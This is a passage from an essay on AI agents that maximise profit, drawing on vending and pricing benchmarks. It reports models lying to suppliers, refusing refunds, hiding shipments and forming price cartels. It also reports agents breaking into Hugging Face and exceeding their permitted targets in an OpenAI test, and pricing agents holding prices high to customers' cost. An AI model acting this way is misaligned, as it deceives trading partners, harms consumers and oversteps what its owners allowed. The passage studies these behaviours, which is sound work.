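| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
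| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

Lying sometimes saved agents money. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price, which cut the agent's cost per soda by about a quarter. But the most successful model didn't lie, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty.

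Honoring refunds also cost little. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If the $655 covers the same six runs, it comes to about $109 a run, roughly 1 percent of the $9,619 GPT-5.6 Sol averaged when running a vending machine alone.

Better conduct has also coincided with worse results. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 had dropped most of its predecessors' deceptive tactics and fixed prices less often, but it also made less money. Honesty may not have been the reason, because at its highest effort setting Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and so had to condense its memory of the business more than twice as often. The improvement in conduct didn't last in Anthropic's next models.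 According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could control the competitor's prices, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

An inexpensive model can pursue an open-ended goal almost as effectively as a flagship. Over a simulated year, GPT-6 Sol reached 93 percent of Astra's balance, and its tokens cost $104, compared with $810 for Astra. If the vending money were real, Astra's owner would still end up with about $380 more than Sol's owner after paying for tokens, but that difference is well within the variation between runs. A firm could therefore cut most of its spending on models without getting a more restrained agent.

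Vending-Bench is designed to reward open-ended pursuit, so it can't show how often real businesses reward it. Andon Labs gave every agent the same goal and didn't tell any of them to stop at, say, $8,000, so the results don't measure how much money an agent would forgo by stopping at a set amount. The penalties were also weak. TechRepublic reports that complaints to management about other agents brought only an automatic reply, and that Opus 5 ignored refund requests in one run because it found no clear penalty for doing so.

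The same company got very different results with real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a trial in which three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists each business's results, which add up to these totals.

| Developer of the model | Sales | Average loss per business |
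|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | $89 |
| Anthropic | 11 | $203 |
| Google | 1 | $256 |

OpenAI's model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first because it spent the least. All three agents lost money over the 77 hours, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten them. The trial was too short to show whether the money the others spent on finding customers would have paid off later, but it shows that pushing harder for profit can lose money when customers are scarce.

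Losses may make agents behave worse. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) simulated small businesses run by agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. They report that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the available ways out of financial trouble were often harmful, such as activities on the dark web. Commoditization could increase this pressure in industries where firms rent the same cheap model and competition lowers their margins, since more agents would then be working for businesses that are losing money.

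### Agents that set prices

Many companies already leave competitive pricing to software. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had agents set prices in a simulated Bertrand market, where every customer buys the cheaper of two identical products. Standard pricing algorithms usually settle on prices close to cost in this market, but they can take hundreds of thousands of rounds to do so.

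A language-model agent can profit from that slowness. In one experiment, an agent received a summary of its recent results every 25 rounds and chose how often to use each of a set of possible prices. In ten runs of 2,000 rounds against each of four standard algorithms, it earned 71 to 72 percent of all profit, mainly by undercutting the algorithms while they were still trying out high prices. That gives a seller who uses one of those algorithms a strong reason to get an agent too.

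When both sellers had agents, consumers' share of the total gain from trade depended on what the agents could see.

| What both agents received | How they set prices | Consumers' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full price history, including the rival's prices | One price every round | 15% |
| Summary of their own results | A mix of prices, revised every 25 or 50 rounds | 95% |

In the first set-up, the agents often noted that undercutting the rival might lead it to cut prices too, so they sometimes rejected a price cut that would have been profitable immediately. Such an agent gives up a sale now to earn more later, and customers pay higher prices as a result. Because this can look like restraint from the outside, the absence of price wars in a market is not evidence that its agents are satisficing.

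In further tests, in a market with slightly different products, the information agents received mattered more than the form of their answers. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues point out that asking a model for every price is expensive, especially for low-value goods. Cheaper tokens make it affordable to consult an agent in every round and show it the full history. But the cost of tokens isn't the only thing that determines whether a seller's agent sees its rivals' prices.

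The agents' advantage mostly disappeared against algorithms that could use the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. One such algorithm took 71 percent of the profit from a language-model agent. When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it and collected most of the profit. Each of those results comes from a single run.

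The markets in these experiments had two to four sellers, no new competitors and no competition authority. The experiments show that an agent that adapts quickly can take most of the profit from a slower rival, so a firm that keeps the slower software may lose a lot. They don't show how much a firm would lose by using an agent that stops at an acceptable profit, because they tested no such agent.

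### Why buyers may pay for limits

Businesses also want agents that behave predictably, stay within a budget and don't cause lawsuits. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the model as the company's most aligned as well as its most capable. After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI designed a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it evidently expected customers to care about the results.

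Whether a buyer is better off with a limited agent depends on who pays for the damage an agent causes. In the earlier example, the furniture company's satisficing agent stopped after cutting the freight bill to $38,500. Suppose a maximizing agent would save another $2,000 a month but has a 1-in-200 chance each month of causing $1 million in damage, perhaps by inventing a competing offer or breaking into a carrier's computers. The expected damage is $5,000 a month. If the company has to pay for all of it, the satisficing agent is the better buy. But if victims rarely discover what happened and the company expects to pay only a fifth of the damage, its expected cost is $1,000 a month, and the maximizing agent is more profitable.

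Laws against deceptive selling and price-fixing can shift that cost to the company, but the agent may not take those laws into account on its own. TechRepublic reports that during the vending test, Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. The article advises companies to write explicit limits into an agent's instructions and to require human approval for price changes, refund denials and claims made to suppliers. It also cites a benchmark in which an explicit instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behavior of every model tested. The article doesn't show how many companies follow its advice.

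Spending gives buyers another reason to want limits. Willison mentions stories of companies surprised by how much their staff's use of language models cost. He sees this as a sign that Anthropic and OpenAI have found products customers want, so high bills have not necessarily made buyers cut back. A fixed dollar budget also allows more use each time prices fall. In the package example, $10 pays for 10 attempts at the old price and 100 at the new one.

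Most of these limits restrict what an agent may do or spend, but not how much success it seeks. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance in the vending test without lying, so a buyer can have an agent that follows some rules and still maximizes within them. Such an agent is safer than one without rules, but the rules protect only against the conduct they cover. Opus 5.5 consistently refused to join cartels but still invented prices when dealing with suppliers. A stopping point doesn't rule out misconduct either, since an agent told to get sodas for $1.00 might lie to reach that price and then stop.

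Demand for true satisficing agents is likely to be strongest for tasks where extra work eventually stops being useful. An agent that stops when a program passes its tests uses fewer tokens and has a more predictable bill than one that keeps polishing, so its owner has a financial reason to prefer it. Lower insurance premiums for agents with a stopping point, or purchasing rules that require one, would be better evidence of this demand than a laboratory's advertising.

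In contests, buyers may want limits on their agents only if their rivals have them too. Suppose the two companies competing for the $100 contract agree to make at most 25 attempts each, when attempts cost 10 cents. Each still wins half the time but spends $2.50 instead of $25, so its average profit rises from $25 to $47.50. If only one company keeps to the limit, its rival will make about 133 attempts, and the limited company will win about 16 percent of the time and make about $13 on average. Both companies would gain if an auction house, a court or a regulator enforced the limit on everyone, but neither has a reason to adopt it alone.
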